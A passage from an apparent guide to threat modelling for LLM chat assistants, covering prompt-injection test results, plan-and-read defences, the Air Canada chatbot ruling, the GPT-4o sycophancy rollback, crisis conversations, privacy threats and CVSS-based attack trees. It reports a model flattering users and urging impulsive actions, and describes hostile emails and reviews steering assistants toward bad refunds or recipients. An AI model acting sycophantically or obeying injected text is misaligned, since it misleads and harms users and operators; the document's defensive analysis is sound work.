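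The last row prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is a real improvement on the previous model, Opus 4.8, against which 31.5 per cent of browser attempts succeeded without safeguards. But the zero is the result for the whole product, in which one layer flags suspicious text before the model acts on it and another blocks dangerous tool calls. A shop that calls the same model from its own software may not get those layers. Even for the product, no successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent, if the scenarios were a random sample of what users meet.

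A team also can't assume that a newer or more capable model resists prompt injection better. In the same browser test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time, against 0.93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful model. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Haiku 5.5, a cheap model that a shop might choose for customer support, was less resistant than the larger models in its family on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Training on more attacks doesn't always help either. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a large collection of attacks may contain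 the same one many times over.

David C's critics can fairly cite these figures to argue that injection has become much rarer in the best models, and a team should account for that when it estimates an attack's chance of success. But the figures come from particular versions of particular models working with code, computers and web pages, not from a support chatbot that reads customer reviews. And because an attacker can keep trying, the figures don't justify taking an arrow off the list the way a parameterised query does.

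### Separating the plan from the reading

Other researchers accept that the model cannot enforce the boundary, so they build one outside the model. David C names a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. In such a design, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns the information the plan needs. Ordinary code then carries out the plan.

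Suppose the user asks the email assistant to find the date of her job interview and send it to her sister. The plan lists the sister as the recipient before any model reads the email. A hostile email can't add another recipient, because the code takes recipients only from the plan. Microsoft's FIDES uses a related idea, information flow control, in which software tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts its use accordingly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as a way to prevent indirect injection deterministically, meaning that code applies the rule every time, whatever the model writes.

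This gives something like a parameterised query's protection to the assistant's actions, but not to what it tells people. The hostile email can still make the second model return the wrong date, which the code will then send to the sister. The approach also requires the user to say in advance what should happen. If she asks the assistant to sort out whatever her landlord wants, the plan has to come from the landlord's email, and whoever wrote that email can influence what the assistant does.

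## Harm without an attacker in conversation

A chat system can do harm even if it never processes a hostile email or a planted review. An honest customer may act on a wrong answer, and a lonely user may come to depend on a product that works as its designers intended. Writers on threat modelling disagree about whether a threat model should include such harm.

Shostack deliberately worded the second question, "What can go wrong?", broadly so that more people could answer it and to avoid an argument about what counts as a threat. He says the question isn't limited to security, but *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, from his own firm, Shostack + Associates, explains it more narrowly as the impact of malicious actors successfully attacking a system. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*'s definition, which is based on security and privacy, would also leave out a wrong answer that leaks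 nothing.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues for a wide scope, in which teams treat over-reliance and persuasive but wrong answers as "first-class concerns" alongside security failures. It says accidental misuse happens when users overestimate what the system knows, apply its output to something it was not designed for, or accept errors because the design makes them hard to spot. In the last case, the team is partly responsible for the over-reliance and can reduce it by changing the design. In its shorter guide, *Complete AI threat modeling*, Microsoft tells teams to map misuse by "adversarial intent". The guide recommends signs of uncertainty and guardrails against over-reliance only for systems that support high-impact decisions, so the team behind a shop's assistant might not think to look for over-reliance.

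The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, which sets web standards, rewrites the four questions to cover harm explicitly. It adds "Who may use or be affected by it?" and extends the next question to "What can go wrong, and what harms may result?" So far only W3C's Security Interest Group has endorsed the draft.

The main argument for a narrow scope is that different kinds of threat require different expertise. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack reviews C2PA's work and distinguishes threats to a system from threats via the system. C2PA, which sets a standard for recording where images and video come from, analyses the two kinds in separate documents. Its harms document combines knowledge of the system with evidence of how similar systems have affected different social groups. An engineer who can find a missing permission check may know nothing about those effects, or about what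 a person in crisis needs to hear. A threat model that covers every possible harm may also grow too long for anyone to use. W3C itself warns against huge tables of threats and vague "areas of concern".

Some researchers have extended threat modelling to cover harm to people, but still assume an attacker. *Threat Me Right* (2025) proposes HARMS, a method for devices that people share with someone who may mean them harm, such as an abusive partner. It cites a list of five threats in domestic abuse. STRIDE covers only two of them, compromised accounts and exposed information, and misses others such as gaslighting and harmful messages. HARMS would help a team see that a partner might read somebody's chats, but because it starts from a person who intends harm, it would not lead the team to consider the risk of a wrong dose of medicine.

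A company can leave unintended harm to a safety team if it has one and the team sees the diagram, but a shop that rents a model and writes a system prompt probably has no such team. The causes of this harm, such as an outdated policy page or a new model version, are also often on the diagram already. It seems better to record these harms in the same threat model and name someone for each who knows enough to deal with it.

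### Confident wrong answers

The healthcare study shows how a narrow scope can leave out a relevant harm. Nagaraja and Bahsi excluded over-reliance because they were not studying hallucination, and they "assume the LLM outputs to be trustworthy", although their introduction warns about false medical advice. The exclusion is reasonable in a paper about attacks, but a hospital that adopted the threat model would also adopt that assumption.

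Suppose a patient with kidney disease asks the assistant whether she can take ibuprofen. The assistant has her records in its context window but overlooks the disease and says yes. Nobody has impersonated her or altered anything, and the logs record the exchange correctly. A threat model that covers only attacks therefore gives the hospital no reason to display the relevant record beside the answer, send questions about drugs to a pharmacist, or count the assistant's mistakes. If a doctor then copies the answer into the patient's notes, her records will contain a false statement that no intruder put there, and the assistant may read it next time.

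W3C's guide remedies this by treating every assumption as a possible source of threats and asking what happens if it is false. Asking this about the assumption that outputs are trustworthy would bring back most of what the study left out.

In a well-documented case from November 2022, a chatbot's wrong answer cost a traveller money. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduced fare.

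In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline added that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

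The case shows how a wrong answer can lead to a loss while every component is apparently working normally. It is not evidence of how often language models make such mistakes. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. A small-claims decision also does not bind other courts.

The Air Canada case also complicates the idea of over-reliance, because the tribunal found that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. Customers cannot match their checking to a chatbot's error rate unless they know the rate, and only the airline could measure it. A team that treats over-reliance as user error may respond by adding a line of small print, but in this case even a link to the correct page did not prevent the loss. Air Canada acknowledged the "misleading words" only in February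 2023, three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot.

### Flattery and agreement

A wrong answer about fares is easy to recognise once somebody looks up the rule, but sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to notice because users often like it. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

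OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and adjusting the models towards higher scores. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Analysing one change at a time tends to miss compositional threats like this.

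The update had been through several checks before release.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | A liking for agreement counted in its favour |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval |
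| Safety tests that can block a release | No block | Mostly covered "direct harms performed by a malicious user" |

The last row is an example of the scope dispute. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but mainly used them to track progress, not to block a release. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's written policy on how its models should behave, discouraged it, but no release test checked for it. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over behaviour issues such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when the evidence is qualitative.

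OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions and too little to how their use of ChatGPT changes over weeks and months. A thumbs-up rates a single reply. If an assistant praises every version of a user's plan to quit her job, she might give each reply a thumbs-up over a month of planning and still regret the result.

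An operator that uses another company's model could receive such a change without altering its own software. Memory is also worth checking, because OpenAI saw cases where it made sycophancy worse, although the company found no evidence that this happens broadly.

### Emotional dependence and users in crisis

OpenAI admitted in the same post that it had not focused on people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious trouble.

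| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These small percentages represent many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the original of that first explanation, reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15 per cent of that is 750,000 people a week. The three groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in how it detects such rare conversations could change the estimates considerably.

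These figures count people with signs of distress or attachment, but they do not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, eased it or made it worse. The count is still useful for a threat model, because it means designers of a general-purpose assistant should expect such users every day. A shop's support assistant will presumably have fewer such users, but customers do mention illness and despair while asking about parcels.

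OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* also reports that GPT-5 improved between its August and October 2025 versions. Its score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on OpenAI's automated test of hard conversations about emotional reliance, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on a similar test for mental health. These scores measure how closely replies follow OpenAI's own written guidelines. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired replies, a more modest gain, though against a different baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so many of them could still reject a reply that follows the guidelines.

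Courts have begun to receive cases about such conversations. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. A reply that gives the number of a crisis line also mentions suicide, so a filter that judged each message separately might well have passed many of the 1,275, and only a review of the whole exchange would show the total.

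### Safeguards over a long conversation

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. The model might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answthat violates the safeguards.

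A data flow diagram cannot show harm that builds up over a conversation. It has one arrow each for the user's message, the conversation history and the reply, and it looks the same at the first message as at the four-hundredth. A team that works through the arrows will ask whether the assistant could give a bad reply to a single message. Examining one input at a time is enough for a login page, because the program can usually check a password without knowing what the customer typed last week.

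Small risks also accumulate. Suppose a safeguard fails in 0.5 per cent of replies, independently each time. Over 200 replies, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^200, or about 63 per cent. If the failure rate rises as the conversation gets longer, as OpenAI's account suggests, the chance is higher.

The meaning of a message can also depend on what came before it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary request may look very different after earlier signs of distress, even if those signs appeared in a separate chat.

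A team can include this in a threat model by adding a second drawing, a state machine, which shows the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Shostack mentions state machines among the ways teams already answer "What are we working on?". In a conversation, the state is whatever the assistant should have learned by now that affects the next reply. The team then asks whether a reply suits the latest message and the state together, and whether the software has updated the state correctly.

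OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. A state machine for an assistant talking to this user might have four states.

| State | Event that leads to it | What a good reply does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The conversation starts | Answers the question | The assistant treats a sign of trouble as a joke |
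| Concern | The user mentions two nights without sleep | Recommends rest and asks how he is | The assistant admires his energy |
| Danger | He asks for a route to drive tonight | Urges him not to drive and suggests someone to call | The assistant gives him the route |
| Recovery | He says he has slept and feels normal | Returns gradually to ordinary help | Every later question gets a warning about sleep |

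Suppose the user mentions the sleepless nights in his third message, spends forty messages on a job application, and then asks for the quickest route from Chicago to Denver. The last message is harmless on its own, and a reply giving directions would pass a test that contained only that message. In the state machine, however, that message moves the conversation from concern to danger.

There may be further threats at the arrows between states. The conversation may have returned to the ordinary state because the software cut the third message to make room in the context window, or because the user opened a new chat. It may also never have left the ordinary state. In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT might not recognise the claim about driving as dangerous and could subtly reinforce it by showing curiosity.

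A team can also attach responses to states. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies. In a state machine, this is a change of state that brings in a different component, which the team can then add to the data flow diagram.

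States are harder to recognise than the drawing makes them look, because the software has to infer them from text. OpenAI has said that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. If 0.15 per cent of users show such signs, only about one in eight flagged users will be among them. The others might include novelists, nurses and people who used a phrase such as "dying of boredom". Calling a relative, for example, could be the right response for a user who is planning suicide but do real harm to users flagged by mistake.

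OpenAI's tests suggest that long conversations have become safer, but it is hard to tell by how much. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. A rate above 95 per cent cannot rise by half, so the later test was presumably harder or OpenAI calculated the improvement differently. The announcement gives no starting rates, so an operator cannot estimate how often the model still fails.

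### LINDDUN and what people disclose

An assistant that keeps track of a user's state across several chats has to store notes about that user. OpenAI's 2026 update stores "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. These may protect the user, but they also record some of the most private things a person can type.

Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that STRIDE doesn't cover all such concerns and recommend a method like LINDDUN, which Deng and colleagues published in 2011. LINDDUN works much like STRIDE. A team draws a data flow diagram, matches types of privacy threat to its elements, and uses threat trees to look for specific ways each could occur. The initials stand for seven types of threat. The examples below are invented and concern a general-purpose assistant with memory.

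| Threat | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone connects separate pieces of data about a person | Questions about a medicine, a landlord and a job, asked weeks apart, form a profile |
| Identifying | Someone works out who the person is | A user with a nickname pastes in a letter that shows her address |
| Non-repudiation | A person cannot deny what she said or did | A saved chat proves that she asked about divorce |
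| Detecting | Someone learns that data exists without reading it | A friend borrows her phone, asks a harmless question and gets an oddly cautious reply |
| Data disclosure | The system collects, keeps or shares more than it needs | The operator stores whole conversations to remember one preference |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | People do not know about the use of their data or cannot control it | She never learns that the assistant has made a note about her drinking |
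| Non-compliance | The operator breaks the law or its own policy | The operator keeps health notes for longer than it promised |

Several of these threats need no attacker. For example, the operator's own memory feature links the three questions in the first row when it works as designed. The Manifesto's definition includes privacy, so even that definition covers some harm that nobody intends.

STRIDE treats non-repudiation as a property to protect, because the shop needs a log to settle an argument about a refund, whereas LINDDUN treats it as a threat, because the same log might embarrass the customer years later. A team that uses both methods might keep the record of the refund and delete the rest of the conversation.

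Collecting less data is unusually difficult in a chat. The designer of a web form can remove the box for health problems, but in a chat the user decides what to disclose, and a warm assistant may encourage people to say more than they would on a form. Users also write about other people. Somebody who asks how to help a sister with a drinking problem has disclosed information about the sister's health, and the sister may never have used the product or agreed to its terms. Asking W3C's question about who may be affected would at least include her in the threat model.

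Some users will also assume that no person reads what they type. OpenAI says a small team reviews conversations in which a user appears to be planning to harm someone else, and that the company may refer an imminent threat to the police. As of August 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for the user's privacy. Another developer could reasonably choose a different policy, but the reviewers belong on the diagram as an external entity or a process, with an arrow showing what they receive.

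OpenAI keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalisation. In its own evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note about violence or self-harm could affect how the assistant treats someone in later chats. The announcement does not mention any way for users to read or correct their summaries. The lack of one would fall under unawareness and unintervenability in LINDDUN.

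Deleting the summaries sooner would reduce most of the threats in the table, but then a user who described a plan to hurt himself on Monday might look like any other user on Wednesday. The right retention period depends on how long such a danger usually lasts. Security engineers and privacy lawyers are unlikely to know that, so OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists.

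## What are we going to do about it? Ranking threats and choosing responses

A team that has listed what can go wrong does not have to fix all of it. Shostack avoids phrasing the third question as "How are we going to fix that?" because a team may also redesign the feature or accept the risk. He takes four possible responses from risk management: mitigate, eliminate, accept and transfer.

Suppose the shop's team worries that someone will talk the assistant into an undeserved refund. The team could eliminate the risk by disconnecting the refund tool and leaving refunds to staff. It could mitigate the risk with code that rejects any refund above fifty dollars, although an attacker could still get smaller sums. It might accept the loss of those smaller sums if they cost less than the staff time the assistant saves. It could also transfer some of the cost through insurance or a contract with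 the model's supplier.

Transferring risk by contract does little about many chat failures, because it shifts only the financial loss. A hospital's supplier may pay compensation for a wrong dose, but the patient has still taken it. An operator can't count on shifting the blame to the software either, as Air Canada found.

Shostack also wants a team to know what it has decided not to do, and why. His example is a team that decides against collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up, because it would have to protect pictures it would never use again. The shop might record that it keeps customer reviews out of refund conversations because strangers write the reviews. A developer who wants to add them next year would see the reason before doing so.

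### Likelihood times impact

Teams usually rank threats by multiplying the likelihood of each one by the harm it would do. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong deadline in 2 per cent of 1,000 monthly conversations about returns, and each mistake costs the shop $15. The expected cost is $300 a month. A leak of customers' addresses might cost $60,000 and happen once in ten years, which averages $500 a month. On these figures, the shop should deal with the leak first.

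The shop can measure the 2 per cent by checking a sample of conversations, but "once in ten years" is a guess. That guess is hard to defend when the attack is just a sentence typed into the chat. An attack on a login page often requires some skill or a flaw in a particular version of some software, whereas anyone who sees a working prompt on a forum can retype it.

Suppose a certain sentence tricks the assistant once in every 1,000 attempts. If ten people try it this month, the chance of at least one success is about 1 per cent. If a popular post leads 5,000 people to try it next month, the chance is over 99 per cent, although the shop has changed nothing. The success rate per attempt can also change if the supplier updates the model or an attacker rewords the sentence.

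Impact is easier to state than likelihood. If the shop assumes, as David C advises, that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, it can work out the worst case from the tools' permissions without predicting anyone's behaviour. Where outsiders' text reaches the model, a team can therefore reasonably assume that some attack will eventually work, and rank the threats from that text mainly by impact. Likelihood is more useful for failures the team can count, such as wrong deadlines.

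### A tree for each goal

In two papers from March 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi tried to estimate likelihood more rigorously for the healthcare assistant they had diagrammed in 2025. They thought the threats on a STRIDE list were too vague to score one by one, because the harm from, say, a tampered knowledge base depends on what happens next. They therefore built an attack tree for each of three goals an attacker might have: altering medical procedures, leaking health records and cutting off access to the system.

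Every path through an attack tree has preconditions (what must already have gone wrong for the attack to work), an execution step and a final impact. In one example, a hospital uses an outside knowledge base without checking its contents (the precondition), an attacker hides an instruction there (the execution), and the assistant recommends a drug that the patient should not take (the impact).

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment*, Nagaraja and Bahsi score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Likelihood depends on how much the attacker must know about clinical procedures and how technically difficult the attack is. Where several paths lead to the same harm, they use the easiest one. For lack of space, they publish scores only for the first goal.

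| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's information affects another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Prompt injection has a likelihood of 4, "Likely", because the attacker needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. Tampering with the model has a likelihood of only 2 or 3. As in the login page's attack tree, closing one path may reduce the risk less than a team expects. Even if the hospital could stop all prompt injection, an attacker could still intercept web traffic, which has a likelihood of 3. The misdiagnosis score would fall only from 20 to 15, or stay at 20 if an insider knew how to take over a session.

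These numbers are judgements, and Nagaraja and Bahsi still planned to have clinicians and security practitioners check them. The products rank the threats by priority, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the risk of a score of 10.

### Scoring how easy an attack is

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi replace the likelihood score with the part of CVSS that measures exploitability, or how easily an attacker can use a flaw:

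E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Each factor has a few permitted values. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the official weights.

| Factor | What it describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Internet 0.85, neighbouring network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
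| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special conditions or preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else must do something | Not required 0.85, required 0.62 |

The weights for privileges assume that the attack stays within the system's own security domain, as the healthcare paper does throughout.

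An easy attack over the internet that needs no privileges and no action by anyone else scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi represent a requirement for human approval by changing the last factor to 0.62, which lowers the score to about 2.84. The reduction is the same whether the approver reads every request or clicks "yes" without looking. This CVSS factor was designed for attacks that require a victim to do something, such as open a file, whereas an approver's job is to refuse bad requests.

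E is also not a probability. According to Mell and colleagues, the experts who maintain CVSS labelled real software flaws by severity and hired mathematicians to fit an equation to the labels. The specification does not explain constants such as 8.22. Mell and colleagues then asked twelve of these experts to compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90 per cent of the flaws in the US national database. The full CVSS scores differed by only 0.13 points on average from the nearest scores that fitted the experts' combined opinion. This is good evidence that CVSS summarises what its own experts think about ordinary software flaws, but it doesn't show that the formula works for language models or that a team can combine its scores along an attack path.

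To score a step in a tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published software flaw that resembles it and borrow that flaw's factors. If several would fit, they take the one that is easiest to exploit. If none fits, they adapt the nearest and record why. Three rules then combine the steps:

- If the attacker can choose between steps, the group gets the highest score among them, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
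- If the attacker needs all of the steps, in any order, the group gets the lowest score, because the hardest step limits the attack.
- If preconditions must come before execution, the path gets the lower of the two scores.

Taking the lowest score ignores the length of the path. Three steps that each score 2.8 give a path score of 2.8, the same as a single step, although most attackers would find three steps harder.

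The paper's small worked example has two alternative preconditions, which score 2.8 and 1.6. The higher is 2.8. The execution step scores 2.1, so the path also scores 2.1. Impact enters only at the end, so that a step shared by several paths does not add harm more than once. Its formula is 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS gives a high loss a value of 0.56 and a low loss 0.22. With one high loss and no others, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. Adding 2.1 and 3.60 gives a base score of 5.7, which CVSS calls medium. (The paper's last line prints 0.56 where this sum should be, apparently a slip.)

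Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule for the complexity of the execution step is harder to defend. They reset it to match the majority of the preconditions and treat a tie as high complexity. They call this "conservative", but high complexity lowers the risk score. In the worked example, one precondition is easy and the other is hard. With only the easy one, an injection step open to anyone on the internet would score 3.89. Adding the hard one lowers the score to 2.22, even though it gives the attacker another option. A cautious team would use the complexity of the easiest precondition instead. This would not change the path scores in the comparison of defences below, because other steps determine them.

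### Defences and their costs

Nagaraja and Bahsi assessed combinations of defences against two attacks that could lead to altered medical procedures. One is prompt injection, and the other is an attack on the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks. They recalculated the scores with the defences in place, but did not attack a running system.

Their tree for prompt injection has five preconditions: a stolen login, a user's infected computer, a malicious user, a stolen access key, and intercepted web traffic. Infecting the computer is the easiest, with a score of 3.89. Defences against these preconditions include multi-factor login, tying each session to a known device, and stricter permissions. Defences at the execution step include cleaning up the text and keeping instructions in marked channels.

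They rate each defence from 1 to 4 by how much engineering work, new infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users it involves. Marked channels score 1, multi-factor login 3 and human approval 4 because of the staff it needs. Each cell below gives the path's exploitability, with the base score in brackets.

| Defences | Prompt injection | Cost | Attack on the orchestrator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
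| None | 3.89 (7.5) | None | 3.89 (7.5) | None |
| Main preconditions only | 2.84 (6.5) | 3 | 2.84 (6.5) | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 1.62 (5.3) | 2–3 | 1.62 (5.3) | 3–4 |
| Execution only | 2.22 (5.9) | 1–3 | 1.62 (5.3) | 2–4 |
| Preconditions and execution | 1.62 (5.3) | 2–4 | 1.62 (5.3) | 3–4 |

If the hospital defends only the users' computers, the attacker can still use the next easiest precondition, which scores 2.84. Once the hospital addresses all five preconditions, the path score falls to 1.62, and adding human approval to the execution step does not lower it further. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this result as useful because it helps teams avoid adding two controls for the same reduction. They would still keep human approval for dangerous clinical actions.

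The cost column gives the range of the individual ratings, not their total. As a result, defending all the preconditions appears slightly cheaper than defending one, even though it includes the same device check and five other measures. A team therefore can't use the column to find the largest reduction for its money, which was one of the questions the paper was meant to answer.

The low score for defending all the preconditions is also somewhat misleading. The tree requires one of the five even for indirect injection, but a stranger who edits an outside knowledge base doesn't need to steal a login or intercept any traffic, and neither did whoever wrote the shop's old customer review. Multi-factor login would be worth having for other reasons, but it wouldn't stop the review from reaching the model.

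Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the comparison keeps impact fixed. Some of the best responses make an attack less harmful but no harder, and these would not change the result. Suppose the hospital limited what the assistant could alter, so that the loss of integrity fell from high to low. The impact would then be 6.42 × 0.22, or 1.41. With exploitability still at 3.89, the base score would be 5.3, the same as after defending all five preconditions. A team that adopts this method should therefore recalculate impact as well. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave logging and alerts out of E because they help after an attack without making it harder, so the team should list those separately.

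### Whether CVSS can rank attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, argue that CVSS barely distinguishes between attacks on language models. They scored 56 published attacks, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of them, and most needed no privileges and no action by another person. The impact factors varied mainly between types, and only attack complexity varied much within a type. For example, of the eight attacks that infer whether particular data was used in training, six scored 8.6 and two scored 6.8, and the whole difference comes from attack complexity.

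Some of this sameness may come from how Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored the attacks. Three language models proposed values, which the researchers averaged after reviewing the reasoning. They had checked the method on nine known software flaws, and the models' CVSS values exactly matched the official ones for seven. But the official scores had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. The main finding is still plausible without the models' scores, because almost anyone can type into a public chatbot over the internet.

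Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the problem comes from scoring each attack in isolation, and that CVSS is more informative when a team applies it to whole paths. Their results only partly support this, because 13 of the 15 main branches in their three trees have the same base score, 7.5, before any defences. They attribute the clustering to their choice of attacks that arrive over a network and do serious harm. They think the score is mainly for comparing defences, while the tree shows where each path is weak.

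That is a fair defence of the trees, which show an engineer that prompt injection depends on users' computers and weak guardrails, while an attack on the orchestrator depends on missing integrity checks. But the number doesn't help a hospital decide which of the 13 to tackle first. The cruder scale of 1 to 5 at least put four risks in order. Nagaraja and Bahsi hope that version 4.0 of CVSS will distinguish attacks better, since version 3.1 can't directly represent attacks such as a prompt that runs up an enormous computing bill. The maintainers of CVSS warn that it measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk.

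A small chat team probably only needs to draw the paths, estimate the worst outcome of each, and look for a step that several paths share. CVSS is more useful to an organisation that already uses it to rank its other software flaws.

### What each response can guarantee

Some responses to a threat prevent it entirely, while others only make it less likely. The difference matters more for a chat system than for most software, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack and an honest customer may ask the same question in many ways. The examples below use the shop again.

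| Response | Example | Effect | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability | The assistant has no refund tool | Guarantees that it cannot issue a refund | Waits for staff |
| Narrow tools and data | Refund code accepts only this customer's orders, up to $50 | Guarantees the limits, but allows misuse within them | Waits for larger refunds |
| Require approval | An employee confirms each refund | Guarantees that someone is asked, but only lowers the chance of a bad refund | Waits for every refund |
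| Filter | A second model checks messages and replies | Lowers the probability | Sometimes finds an honest message blocked |
| Change instructions | The system prompt says to ignore commands in reviews | Lowers the probability | Usually none, unless the assistant becomes too cautious |
| Retrain | The supplier trains the model to resist injection | Lowers the probability | May get more refusals or other changes in behaviour |
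| Warn the user | A notice says to check the returns policy | Lowers the probability of harm, if the customer reads it | Has to do the checking |

Removing the refund tool guarantees that the shop's assistant can't issue a refund, but the assistant can still promise one, and the customer may hold the shop to it. For important facts, such as the returns deadline, the shop can have ordinary code insert the exact paragraph from its returns policy instead of having the model restate it. The answer will be stiffer, and the code may still choose the wrong paragraph, but the model can't change the deadline.

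Narrowing is often the best compromise for a tool that customers need. It mostly burdens the engineers and the few customers whose requests exceed the limit.

How well approval works as a safeguard depends on what the approver sees. If the model writes the summary that the employee reads, a hostile review may have influenced both the refund request and the reasons given for approving it. The screen should therefore show the order, the amount and the delivery record directly from the database. Employees also pay less attention when approvals become routine, so it is better to require approval only for large or irreversible actions. Requiring it for every action would take more staff time and might well catch fewer bad requests.

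Filters can miss messages they should catch, and they can also block honest ones. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of honest messages and the shop receives 10,000 a month, about 100 messages go unanswered. A filter may do better at catching failures that involve no attacker, such as a reply that mentions a refund period the shop does not offer, because nobody is trying to get round the filter.

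Changing the instructions takes little work and is worth trying first, as long as the team uses other defences too. David C reports that marking outside text as data can make injection harder, and that even XML tags (labels that show where a passage starts and ends) can help. But in the STRIDE-AI trial, 15 per cent of attacks still succeeded after changes of this kind, so the shop could not safely connect an unlimited refund tool.

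The shop usually can't retrain the model, but it can choose a supplier whose models resist injection well. It can then test each new version, because training that improves one behaviour may worsen another.

Warnings are the weakest response in the table. They leave the job of catching errors to the person who knows least about how often the assistant is wrong, as in the Air Canada case. A warning helps more when it is specific and appears at the right moment. For example, an assistant could show "check this date against the original email" beside an interview date, with a link to the email.

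Teams often combine several of these responses. A team can start with the worst outcome it is unwilling to accept and rule it out with a limit in ordinary code. Filters, instructions and better models can then reduce the risks that remain.

### Limiting what a chat system can combine

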